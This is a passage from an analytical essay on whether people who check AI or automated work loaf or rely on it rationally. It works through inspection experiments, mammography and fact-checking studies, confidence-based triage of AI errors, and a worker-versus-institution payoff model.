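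The scores in the circuit-board study also suggest that only some students stopped paying attention. If everyone in the robot group had the same 66% chance of finding each defect the robot missed, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 1.06, but it was 1.59. The scores would fit if about a third of the group found only 28% of these defects and the rest did as well as the students working alone. Other splits would fit too, but it is unlikely that everyone relaxed by the same small amount.

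### What a sensible inspector would expect

By the end of the third block, a student in the robot group had seen 72 correct marks and no misses. Suppose she began with a uniform prior, meaning that she thought every miss rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. After n correct marks and no misses, Bayes' theorem puts the expected miss rate at 1/(n + 2), which is 1/74 here. If the last block has another 24 defects, the number that she should expect the robot to miss is

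24 × 1/74 ≈ 0.3

She should think there is a 75% chance that the robot will miss nothing, and about a 1 in 1,500 chance that it will miss five or more.

These figures don't depend much on her starting assumptions. If she realises she would find only about 80% of the defects the robot misses, her clean record is slightly weaker evidence, and she should expect about 0.4 misses. If she began as suspicious as someone who had already seen the robot miss 2 of 20 defects, she should expect about 0.5.

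About one board in four had a defect for the students working alone to find, while a student with the robot should have expected an unmarked defect on about one board in 250. To calculate how far this should move her criterion, we can use the invented false alarm rate of 10% from the earlier example and assume that her criterion was right when she worked alone and that misses and false alarms are as bad as before. The best criterion in the last block would then cut her hit rate from 85% to about 19%. By this calculation, the students who still found 66% were too suspicious rather than too relaxed.

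This is also a simple explanation for the equal search times. A student with a stricter criterion would spend as long on each board as someone working alone and uncover as much of it, but find fewer defects while paying just as much attention.

Even looking without seeing may be partly rational. Concentrating is tiring, so a student who expects to find almost nothing might keep uncovering the boards, as instructed, but concentrate less. Whether she concentrates too little depends on how much a missed defect matters to her. These students received course credit, and the study describes no reward for finding defects. A student who cared only about the credit had no reason to concentrate, but one who wanted the best possible result for the team had good reason to.

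People's reactions to the life-support aid fit Bayesian learning only in part. In the second experiment, only 2 of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail once at the start later accepted a wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Bayesian learning predicts a difference in this direction, because one early failure roughly doubles the failure rate that a learner with a uniform prior should expect. But such a learner should also trust the aid more after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5. Among students who had never seen it fail, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and only 3 of 22 did so after 20. The numbers are too small to show that a longer record makes people more careful, but there is no sign that it makes them less careful.

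### Why the circuit boards can't settle it

The published analysis of the circuit-board study doesn't report false alarm rates. Without them, the fall in hit rate from 85% to 66% could mean a stricter criterion, a loss of sensitivity (d′) or both, as the earlier example with the same two hit rates showed. Counting the students' wrong marks would help to distinguish these, and may be possible because the researchers have put their data online.

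With only five missed defects, we also can't tell which students stopped paying attention or whether any particular student became less sensitive. A person who finds 80% of defects on average will find all five about a third of the time and three or fewer about a quarter of the time.

The most serious problem is that the groups faced different base rates. The students working alone had 24 unmarked defects to find in every block, while those with the robot had none for about an hour and then five. The experiments on rare targets showed that rarity alone can raise misses from 10% to 30% or 40%. Here misses rose from 15% to 34%, so rarity could account for the whole difference. Ruling this out would have required a third group that worked alone on boards with equally few defects.

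The groups may also have attracted different people. The researchers advertised two separate studies to the same participant pool, one on "human–robot collaboration" and one on "visual inspection", so that people would know in advance whether they would work with a robot. Perhaps those who signed up to work with a robot already had more faith in robots.

### When the first inspector is a person

Experiments on human double checks use a similar design and help show how much depends on the partner being a machine. Cymek and Manzey (2022), in *Sequential human redundancy*, gave people three tasks at once, including checking the quality of chemical products. Some did this check after a colleague had already done it. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, reports that when second checkers could see the ratings of a highly reliable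 colleague, they checked much less than people working alone and caught fewer faulty products, but when the ratings were hidden, they checked as much as people working alone.

So knowing that somebody else had also done the check wasn't enough to make people put in less effort. They had to see that the colleague was good at it, as rational reliance predicts. Loafing researchers can reply that people also loaf more when a partner performs well, because their own contribution seems less necessary.

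Another detail favours loafing. The second checkers didn't put the effort they had saved into the other task for which they alone were responsible. If they had cut back because their attention was more useful elsewhere, we'd expect them to do better elsewhere. (They may simply have valued the rest.)

Cymek also describes two older experiments in which people responded to how good their partner actually was. In Conte and Jacobs (1997), people who checked a document after a highly reliable reader spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable reader didn't. In Bertović (2016), people inspected ultrasound images of a copper part after a first inspector who found only 66% of the flaws. Some were told that this inspector was highly experienced, but they found as many flaws as those who weren't told. The partner's visible mistakes seem to have mattered more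 than the partner's reputation.

Cymek's own experiments removed the competing tasks. People searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E among similar-looking Fs, under mild time pressure. Each block of 80 images contained nine Es. In the first experiment, people working in pairs couldn't see each other's marks. They searched as hard and found as many Es as people working alone.

In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. Like the robot's, these marks were perfect for three blocks. In the fourth block the partner marked nothing, which left all nine targets for the second inspector to find. This time the second inspectors found almost as many as people working alone, an average of 3.05 of the nine compared with 3.21. But they made far fewer false alarms, averaging 0.42 over the whole session compared with 1.58.

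Cymek suggests that the second inspectors had a stricter criterion, but that should also have reduced their hits. If we count false alarms per image without a target, and assume that the second inspectors were only as good as the people working alone at telling targets from noise, they should have found about 2 of the 9, but they found 3. The comparison is rough, because the false alarms come from the whole session and the hits only from the last block. The second inspectors may well have relaxed their criterion after noticing that their partner had started to miss things. They also uncovered slightly more of the images in that block, which Cymek attributes to the partner's misses.

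By the Bayesian calculation, a second inspector with a uniform prior who has seen 27 correct marks should expect about 0.3 unmarked targets in the last block, almost the same as for the circuit boards. But hits dropped clearly beside the robot and hardly at all beside the human partner, so this expectation can't be the whole explanation. One possible reason for the difference is that second inspectors and people working alone had the same number of unmarked targets in Cymek's last block, while in the circuit-board study second inspectors had 5 and people working alone had 24. People working alone also found 85% of the five circuit defects but only 36% of the Es, so the tasks differed greatly in difficulty.

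Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests a larger drop when people have several tasks. The two studies of human double checks fit that, but the circuit-board result doesn't, because those students had only one task.

Two other studies address loafing beside machines more directly, but neither has people check a machine's work for errors as the clerk does. In *Social Loafing with Robots*, Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people fill gift bags with cotton balls, partly alongside a human or robot partner and partly as a team with a shared output. People did equally well in every condition, but they reported the least effort when teamed with the robot, which they thought performed worse than the human partner. Rational reliance would predict less effort beside the better partner, so this result favours loafing, but only if we trust people's reports of their effort over their output.

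*Idle Minds* (2025) reports experiments on whether AI makes people in a team loaf. The effect varied with how strongly people perceived the AI's presence and how confident they were in their own knowledge. The link with confidence doesn't favour either account, because someone who knows less than the AI has a good reason to leave more to it.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

The main comparison should hold the base rate of defects fixed and change only whether an AI has been involved. Suppose people inspect boards, 1 in 20 of which has an unmarked defect. The researchers tell everybody this figure and confirm it with feedback. Half the people hear that the boards come from a careful factory, and the rest hear that an AI has already inspected them. The boards are identical, so a sensible inspector would check equally in either group, and anyone who checks less because an AI shares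 the task is loafing.

Everyone should first inspect a set of boards alone, to give a baseline for their hits, false alarms and time. The researchers should also fix the payoffs, for example 20 cents for each defect found and 5 cents off for each false alarm, and give people a paid way to use the time they save. They can then calculate how much checking would earn the most and compare it with how much people actually checked.

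Each person needs to face enough errors, which usually means planting them. The standard error of a hit rate h measured on n errors is

√(h(1 − h)/n)

If a person's true hit rate is 0.8, the standard error of their measured hit rate is 0.18 with five errors and 0.04 with 100. With only five errors per person, a very large group could still give a precise average, but it would tell us little about whether everyone had relaxed slightly or a few people had stopped looking.

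The experiment should also vary the AI's reliability separately from whether anyone can identify an individual's results. Teams often differ from people working alone in both respects, which makes it hard to know what caused a change in checking.

| Comparison | If people loaf | If people rely rationally |
|---|---|---|
| Same known defect rate, with or without an earlier AI inspection | They check less after the AI | They check equally |
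| An AI that leaves many defects or few | They check less beside the better AI, and too little beside both | They check less beside the better AI, and about the right amount beside both |
| Individual results identified or pooled, with the same pay | They check more when identified | They check equally, unless being identified matters to them |
| Higher pay for each defect found | They check more, but still less than people without the AI | They check more, and as much as people without the AI |
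| d′ compared with time spent | d′ falls even when they save no time | d′ falls only as far as the saved time and effort justify |

In the second row, both accounts predict less checking beside the better AI, and they differ only over whether people cut back too much. If people checked too little in both conditions of the main comparison, they would be making a mistake but not loafing, because the AI's involvement wouldn't be the cause.

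Planting errors also creates a difficulty, because it raises the base rate. If 1 board in 200 had a residual error, a person would need to inspect 20,000 boards to meet 100 errors, which would take about 61 hours at 11 seconds per board. At 1 in 20 it would take about 6 hours, which is feasible over several sessions, but we would then learn how people check when errors are ten times as common. Cymek notes that airports insert fake threats into X-ray images so that screeners find more of the real ones. A company that plants errors to measure its checkers will probably improve their checking in the same way, so its measurements will overstate how well they checked before. The planted errors should also be about as hard to find as the ones the AI leaves, which may be harder than average.

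The row on identified results is the hardest to test cleanly. *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, an earlier study by Cymek, found that people who monitored automation in pairs did fewer cross-checks and caught 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Those in pairs who expected individual feedback did about as well as people working alone. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* also found that people cut back less when they expected feedback on their own performance.

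When people check more because their individual results can be identified, researchers usually take this as a sign of loafing. But being identified also changes the consequences of missing a fault. If nobody can tell who missed it, the checker bears almost none of the blame, so a selfish but rational person will check less. Paying everyone the same doesn't remove this effect, because people also don't want to look careless. Researchers could measure how much this matters to people and include it in the payoffs. For example, if identifying people's results raises their checking by as much as an extra 10 cents per defect would, being identified is worth about 10 cents per defect to them.

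### Measuring what people lose

Even a good experiment needs a way to tell whether its results show loafing or rational reliance, and *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) provides part of one. At Paderborn University and online, 131 people classified 216 images without help, and later classified images with advice from a simulated AI. Some judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, and others sorted geometric shapes. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell steadily to 45% over the next three blocks, and then recovered.

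Peters and Scharlau estimated d′ and c with a hierarchical Bayesian model. The model gives a range of plausible d′ values for each person and assumes that people in the same condition are drawn from a common distribution. When someone has faced only a few pieces of wrong advice, the range is wide and the estimate depends more on the rest of the group's results. This would be useful in an inspection experiment with few residual errors, though it can't replace the data that more errors would have provided.

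They then subtracted each person's d′ without help from their d′ with advice, separately for right and wrong advice. The average d′ was 0.95 without help and 1.83 with advice. With right advice it was 2.46, and with wrong advice it was 0.28. One group had been told to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. These people gained less from right advice than the others, and wrong advice didn't clearly harm them less.

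Peters and Scharlau treat reliance as appropriate if people gain from right advice and lose almost nothing from wrong advice. This standard is too demanding for someone who can't tell which advice is wrong. A person with a d′ of 0.95 is right about 68% of the time. She should usually follow an AI that is right 90% of the time, and will then be wrong in most of the cases where the AI is wrong. A loss in those cases doesn't show that she relied on it too much.

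*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. It looks at how people choose when the AI's answer differs from their own, and splits the lost performance into *reliance loss*, which comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from siding with it on the wrong cases.

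Suppose the clerk and the software disagree about 100 forms. On 60 of them the expenses are simple, and the software is right about 54. The other 40 involve bills that several colleagues shared, and the software is right about only 8. If the clerk always sided with the software, she would get 62 right, and if she always sided with herself, she would get 38 right. The best policy is to side with the software on the simple expenses and with herself on the shared bills, which gets 54 + 32 = 86 right. Good judgement about whom to believe can therefore give her up to 24 more correct decisions than always siding with the software.

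She follows the software on 50 of the simple forms and 20 of the shared bills, and gets about 66 right. That is 70 times in all, when 60 would have been best. If she had chosen the best 70 cases for following it, she would have got 80 right.

| | Correct decisions | Share of the possible gain of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance loss (86 − 80) | 6 | 25% |
| Discrimination loss (80 − 66) | 14 | 58% |
| Gain she achieved (66 − 62) | 4 | 17% |

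Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so warning people to trust the AI less would address the smaller part of the problem.

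In another experiment they reanalysed, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little by consulting them. We can't learn much from such a study about how well people choose when to object.

The method covers only cases where the clerk's own judgement differs from the AI's, so it leaves out errors she would have missed anyway. Researchers also need to know what she would have decided without the AI. They can learn this from an unaided first session like the one in Paderborn. If they instead ask her to judge each form just before she sees the AI's answer, they make her look at forms she might otherwise have skipped.

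The rational decision-maker in this framework also takes in all the available information without effort, so anyone who sensibly saves effort will show a discrimination loss. Suppose finding out whether a form involves a shared bill takes £1 of the clerk's time, and a wrong decision costs the office £5. Avoiding the 14 errors in her discrimination loss would take £100 of her time and save £70.

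## Which of the AI's errors go uncaught?

When the clerk disagreed with the software, she lost more by following it on the wrong forms than by following it too often. Similarly, it matters which forms she checks. Suppose an AI processes 10,000 items, of which 5% are rare cases, and it gets 99.5% of the common cases right but only 70% of the rare ones.

| | Items | AI's accuracy | Errors | Checks needed to find one error |
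|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cases | 9,500 | 99.5% | 47.5 | 200 |
| Rare cases | 500 | 70% | 150 | 3.3 |
| All items | 10,000 | 98% | 197.5 | 51 |

A checker who has time for 500 items and picks them at random will expose 5% of the errors, or about 10. If she checks the 500 rare cases instead, she will expose 150, or 76%. (This assumes that she spots every error in an item she checks.)

The overall figure of 98% is correct, but it is a poor guide to which cases she should check. With £1 checks and £100 mistakes, Deming's tipping point is again 1%. If she went by the overall error rate of 2%, she would check everything, which would cost £10,000 and prevent £19,750 in losses. Checking only the rare cases would cost £500 and prevent £15,000, leaving the office £4,750 better off. If a mistake costs only £40, the tipping point rises to 2.5%, and she would check nothing based on the overall rate,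 even though the AI gets nearly a third of the rare cases wrong.

So she may be right to stop checking the common cases but badly wrong to stop checking the rare ones. If she cuts her checking evenly, opening a random half of all the items, she does 5,000 checks and leaves about 99 errors, 75 of them in the rare cases. If she checks only the rare cases, she does a tenth as many checks and leaves about 48 errors. But a manager who counted opened items would think she had almost stopped working.

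She needs some idea of where the AI fails, but she doesn't need to sort the items perfectly. Suppose she recognises 80% of the rare cases and mistakes 5% of the common ones for rare. She then checks 875 items and finds 62% of the errors, while 875 random checks would find 9%.

### Do people learn where an AI fails?

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, tested this with a game. Players recruited online decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin suggested an answer, which they could accept or replace by pressing a button that computed the right one. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct suggestion, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing the button. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.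 The players had no way to judge the objects themselves, so to do well they had to learn when Marvin made mistakes.

Marvin's errors followed a rule. In one version, it was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. Players learned the rule from feedback after each round. One player began by distrusting small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter. Players did worse when the rule had two parts ("red squares or small circles") and when the objects had more features.

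Players also had trouble when Marvin was sometimes right about objects that fit the rule and sometimes wrong about objects that didn't. When it was wrong about 85% of the objects that fit the rule and 15% of the rest, the share of players who made the best choice stayed near 50%. Players still improved with practice when it was wrong about 70% or 85% of the objects that fit the rule and never wrong about the others.

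This is discouraging, because real AIs make scattered errors too. But the players had little reason to learn in that condition. For objects outside the rule, accepting Marvin's answer earned 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when Marvin was never wrong about them. A player who gave up and pressed the button every time lost very little. The AI in the worked example makes far fewer errors on common cases than Marvin did in that condition, so its pattern may be easier to learn.

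On the other hand, Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, which probably also removed some slow learners. Players also found out after every round whether Marvin had been right, whereas a clerk finds out only about the forms she checks well enough.

People may notice how often an AI fails more readily than which tasks it fails on. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams. One, three or five failed, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex. The participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

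The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the failures were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, but that difference wasn't significant. Some people may still have spotted the pattern, because bidding less for one kind of diagram and more for the other could leave their average bid unchanged.

People changed their bids only a little even in response to the number of failures. Someone who took the AI's record at face value and didn't mind risk would have bid 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five. People had to write the AI's instructions themselves and may have doubted that they could, but that doubt should have lowered both bids by the same proportion.

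Developers could tell people where the AI fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. For the clerk, this might be a note that the software often gets shared bills wrong.

Explaining how an AI works may lead people to miss more of its errors. In the experiment described in *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. Some had read a description of what the assistant does, and others a description of how it works. The second group understood the assistant better and found it more usable, but left more grammatical errors in their letters. The sample was small, and the result covers only one kind of error. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little research has compared how different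 patterns of AI errors affect the people who work with it.

### When the AI and the checker miss the same errors

Suppose an AI misses 10% of errors and the checker misses 20%. If their misses are independent, only 2% of errors get past both. But some errors are hard for everyone. Let 1,000 errors consist of 800 easy ones and 200 hard ones:

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
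| In the work at the start | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the AI | 20 (2.5%) | 80 (40%) | 100 (10%) |
| Missed by the checker, working alone | 80 (10%) | 120 (60%) | 200 (20%) |
| Missed by both | 2 | 48 | 50 (5%) |

Within each group, the AI's misses and the checker's are independent. Overall, though, both miss 50 of the same errors, rather than the 20 expected if their misses were independent, because both tend to miss the hard ones.

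The same table shows how a checker's hit rate can mislead. Working alone, the checker catches 80% of errors. After the AI has been through the work, she catches 50 of the 100 that remain, or 50%. She is checking as carefully as before, but the drop would look like loafing to someone who saw only the two hit rates.

A fair test would collect errors that the AI missed, put them into work that people check without an AI, and compare how often people catch them with and without the AI. In the circuit-board experiment, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch kept the comparison fair by scoring both groups on the same five defects.

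Deming's tipping point is also higher when the remaining errors are hard to find, so a second check can be least worthwhile for the errors that most need one.

Breast screening provides some evidence that an AI's misses are harder than average. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) compares cancers missed by an AI with those missed by human readers. The types of cancer were similar, with masses making up about 40% of each group. But radiologists who looked back at the images rated only 17% of the AI's misses as "very visible", compared with 26% of the human ones. On average, they put the chance of malignancy at 26% for the lesions the AI missed and 34% for those the human readers missed. As the title indicates, the AI and the human readers disagreed on these cases, so they provide little evidence about the cancers that both would miss.

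Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists read mammograms on which a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist, had already marked suspicious areas. The second reader agreed in 303 of the 316 readings where the first reader had marked a cancer, but found the cancer in only 20 of the 52 where the first reader had missed it. First readers had caught about 84% of cancers, so if second readers were equally good and their misses were independent of the first readers' misses, they should have found about 44 of the 52.

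The missing marks may have reassured the second readers, or the 52 cancers may simply have been hard to see. Sossavi and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, because the second readers never saw the same images without marks. The 52 include cancers missed by human first readers as well as by the AI.

These radiologists weren't especially deferential to the AI. When the first reader made a mistake, their odds of correcting it were about twice as high if that reader was the AI rather than a person, mainly because they rejected the AI's false alarms. Telling them whether the first reader was an AI or a person raised the share of mistakes they corrected from 14% to 19%. But they had read a summary of the AI's common failures beforehand, which few checkers get.

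They dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms about large benign calcifications, but only 21% of those about benign masses. Most of the cancers in the set were masses, so the AI's false alarms were more likely to go uncaught when they resembled actual cancers.

Dependence can also come from the AI's advice itself. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), radiologists looked for fractures in children with brittle bone disease. Their agreement score per examination rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they had the AI's help. The AI may have helped them all find the same real fractures. But if they were all following the AI, a second radiologist who had seen its output would be a weaker check than usual.

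An AI may also fail at things people find easy, such as counting the letters in a word. A checker should then catch more of its errors than her usual hit rate suggests, but only if she looks, and she may not bother to check something so simple.

### What wrong advice does to a checker

An AI's answer can also mislead someone who does look. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

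| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI's suggestions were right for 70% of those 40 mammograms. If the rates in the table applied throughout, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. Only the very experienced did as well as someone who copied every suggestion would have. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, shows that this group had only five radiologists.

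These figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't measure how much wrong suggestions lowered accuracy compared with no suggestion. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right unaided, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

The radiologists also had some reason to trust the suggestions. Someone who starts with a uniform prior and sees ten correct suggestions should expect 8% of later ones to be wrong and put the chance of 12 or more errors in the next 40 at 3.5%. The researchers had arranged the misleading record. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

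*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a smaller experiment, had nine readers examine 20 brain scans both with and without an AI. On scans where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, the inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without it but in only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 either way. Wrong advice can therefore make people less accurate than they would be alone, though the very experienced readers in this small group showed no such drop.

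How the AI presents its advice also matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Different groups, averaging 72 people, saw different parts of its output. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right about only 60.5% of them, less often than people without help.

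People who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unaided people when the AI was right (79% correct compared with 71%), and no worse when it was wrong (64% compared with 62%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A verdict with a confidence score also made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, but a verdict alone had no clear effect.

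The quotations probably did no harm because an AI may find useful evidence even when its verdict is wrong. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they also had an argument for the wrong answer.

Showing raters only the evidence, as quotations, no longer helped in a later round, when raters from the same pool had become more practised and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. In that round, the version with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate overall.

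### Can the AI's confidence show where to check?

Many AIs can report how confident they are in each answer. People usually ask whether this confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A checker needs more than calibration. An AI that is right on 98% of items and reports 98% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but the checker can't use its confidence to choose which items to check.

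She needs the AI to have high *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is the extent to which its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them completely.

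Li and Steyvers had 110 people watch moving dots and name the most common of four colours. After guessing, each person saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time but differed in metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The middle column of the table gives people's accuracy after seeing the advice. The last column applies Li and Steyvers's model to an AI that is right 98% of the time. The model assumes that confidence, on a log-odds scale, follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers.

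| Metacognitive sensitivity | People's final accuracy with a 66%-accurate AI | Share of errors in the least confident 5% of answers from a 98%-accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 67% | 5% |
| 0.76 | 69% | 25% |
| 0.89 | 73% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 78% | 93% |

People were right about 55% of the time before they saw any advice. A fifth AI was right only 55% of the time but had a sensitivity of 0.99, and people who used it also reached 78% accuracy. They did better with it than with the more accurate AIs whose sensitivity was 0.89 or less, because they could tell when to ignore it.

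Jain and colleagues' fact-checker gives a realistic example of how many errors people could catch by checking an AI's least confident verdicts. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict. It was wrong on roughly 236 of 1,918 sentences. The 280 least confident verdicts, 15% of the total, contained about 111 of those errors, or 47%. Checking the same number of verdicts at random would find about a third as many.

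Confidence helped here partly because the AI's accuracy fell faster than people's as its confidence fell. Accepting the AI's confident verdicts and giving the other 280 sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or to 91.3% if those people also saw the AI's search results and quotations. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences.

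At 91.3% accuracy, about 167 verdicts are still wrong. The AI made about 125 of these errors, or three-quarters, with high confidence, and nobody checked them. People can't catch any of these 125 by more carefully reviewing the 280 sentences they receive.

Confident errors are also a problem for a checker who sees everything, because she has good reason to want more evidence before objecting to a confident answer. If the AI in the opening example doesn't recognise rare cases as unusual, it may be just as confident about them as about common ones. She would then do better to choose which answers to check by the kind of case than by the AI's confidence. She should also check a few confident answers at random to learn how often they are wrong.

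Dratsch suggested in the press release that showing the AI's confidence could protect people from wrong advice. Li and Steyvers's results support this, but in Jain and colleagues' study, people who saw a verdict with a low confidence score still did worse when the verdict was wrong. Li and Steyvers's participants, who judged dots, saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn how far to trust the confidence scores. Jain and colleagues also analysed only low-confidence sentences, where the scores differed less. If checkers get no feedback, using the AI's confidence to decide which items they receive is probably safer than showing it beside a verdict.

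### When the AI or its work changes

A checker's knowledge of where an AI fails can go out of date. Suppose the AI in the opening example stays the same, but rare cases rise from 5% of the work to 15%. Its overall accuracy falls from 98% to 95%, and errors per 10,000 items rise from about 198 to about 493. If the checker still has time for only 500 items, checking rare cases now exposes about 30% of the errors instead of 76%.

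An update that makes the AI more accurate can still make the finished work worse. Suppose a new version makes errors in 5% of rare cases, down from 30%, but in 1% of common ones, up from 0.5%. It makes 120 errors in 10,000 items instead of about 198, so its overall accuracy rises to 98.8%. But if the checker still looks only at the rare cases, the number of errors she misses doubles from about 48 to 95.

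Bansal and colleagues report earlier experiments in which a more accurate update made people and the AI perform worse together. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that developers should keep updates compatible with what users have learned to expect. One measure of compatibility is the share of items the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Developers can include this measure in training so that the AI avoids new errors where people have learned to trust it, though they may have to give up some accuracy.

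People can adjust to a change in an AI's accuracy if they know enough about the circumstances. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which the AI's accuracy dropped from 100% to 60% partway through. People who had information about the conditions behind each decision were better at judging when to follow the AI. For example, a clerk who knows that the company has just opened an office abroad has a reason to start checking foreign receipts again before she finds any mistakes in them.

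Unusual inputs can cause the same problem without any change in the AI. In the fracture study, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 cases and were right in 76. In about two-thirds of those 76, the AI had missed a fracture. These figures include only the AI errors that most of the radiologists caught, so they don't show how often the radiologists and the AI were both wrong. Still, when several checkers see something the AI hasn't reported in an unfamiliar kind of case, the AI's good record on ordinary cases is a poor reason to overrule them.

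## Can reduced checking suit the worker and harm the institution?

An error that gets past everyone costs somebody money, but often not the person who could have caught it. The expense office gains from full checks when more than 1% of forms contain a mistake, but the clerk's salary is the same either way. Suppose the only downside of a check for her is tedium, which she would pay 20p to avoid. Suppose also that the embarrassment of a missed mistake is as bad for her as losing £1 on average, because the office rarely finds out who missed it. By Deming's rule, checking is worthwhile for her only when more than 20% of forms contain a mistake.

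Without software, 5% of forms contain mistakes, and the office wants every form checked while the worker would rather check none. They still disagree if software leaves mistakes on 2% of forms. If it leaves mistakes on only 0.5%, they agree that checking isn't worthwhile.

Loafing and rational reliance can overlap. In Karau and Williams's collective effort model of social loafing, people work hard when they expect their effort to improve the group's result and expect that result to bring them something they value. People whose effort changes little, or who gain nothing from the result, do less, so they too are weighing effort against reward. A clerk who stops checking because the software also checks may therefore be relying on it rationally, given what she personally has at stake, even though she is loafing when judged by what the office has at stake.

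### Doing the task, checking the AI or just accepting its work

Huang and colleagues built a model of this conflict. A worker can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI. If she delegates it, she chooses how much effort, s, to put into checking, from 0 to 1. If she finds an error, she redoes the task by hand.

Let p_a be the chance that the AI gets the task right, p_w the chance that the worker does, and φ(s) the chance that she notices an AI error when she checks with effort s. A delegated task then ends up right with probability

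p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

The second part covers the cases where the AI is wrong, the worker notices, and she gets it right herself.

In the paper's default numbers, the institution has more at stake than the worker. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, a difference of 14, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12, a difference of 26. The worker bears the full cost of her effort, but the institution counts only 30% of it. Using the AI costs nothing, and checking with full effort costs the worker 1. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%.

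If doing the task by hand costs her C, her net gain from checking is

(1 − p_a) × (14 × p_w − C) × φ(s) − s

When the worker notices an error, she has a 75% chance of turning a failure into a success, but she must spend C to redo the task. She chooses the effort, possibly zero, that maximizes her net gain. The default detection formula is φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is her checking ability.

Take a worker who is quick at the task (C = 1.25) but bad at checking (α = 0.1), so that even with full effort she would notice only 17% of the AI's errors. Checking isn't worth the effort for her. If she works by hand, her payoff is

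14 × 0.75 − 6 − 1.25 = 3.25

and if she accepts the AI's work unchecked, it is

14 × 0.65 − 6 = 3.10

She therefore works by hand, and the institution's payoff is 26 × 0.75 − 12 − 0.3 × 1.25, or 7.13.

Now the institution buys a better AI, which is right 70% of the time. Her payoff from accepting its work unchecked rises to 3.80, so she delegates every task and checks nothing. The share of tasks done right falls from 75% to 70%, and the institution's payoff falls to 6.20.

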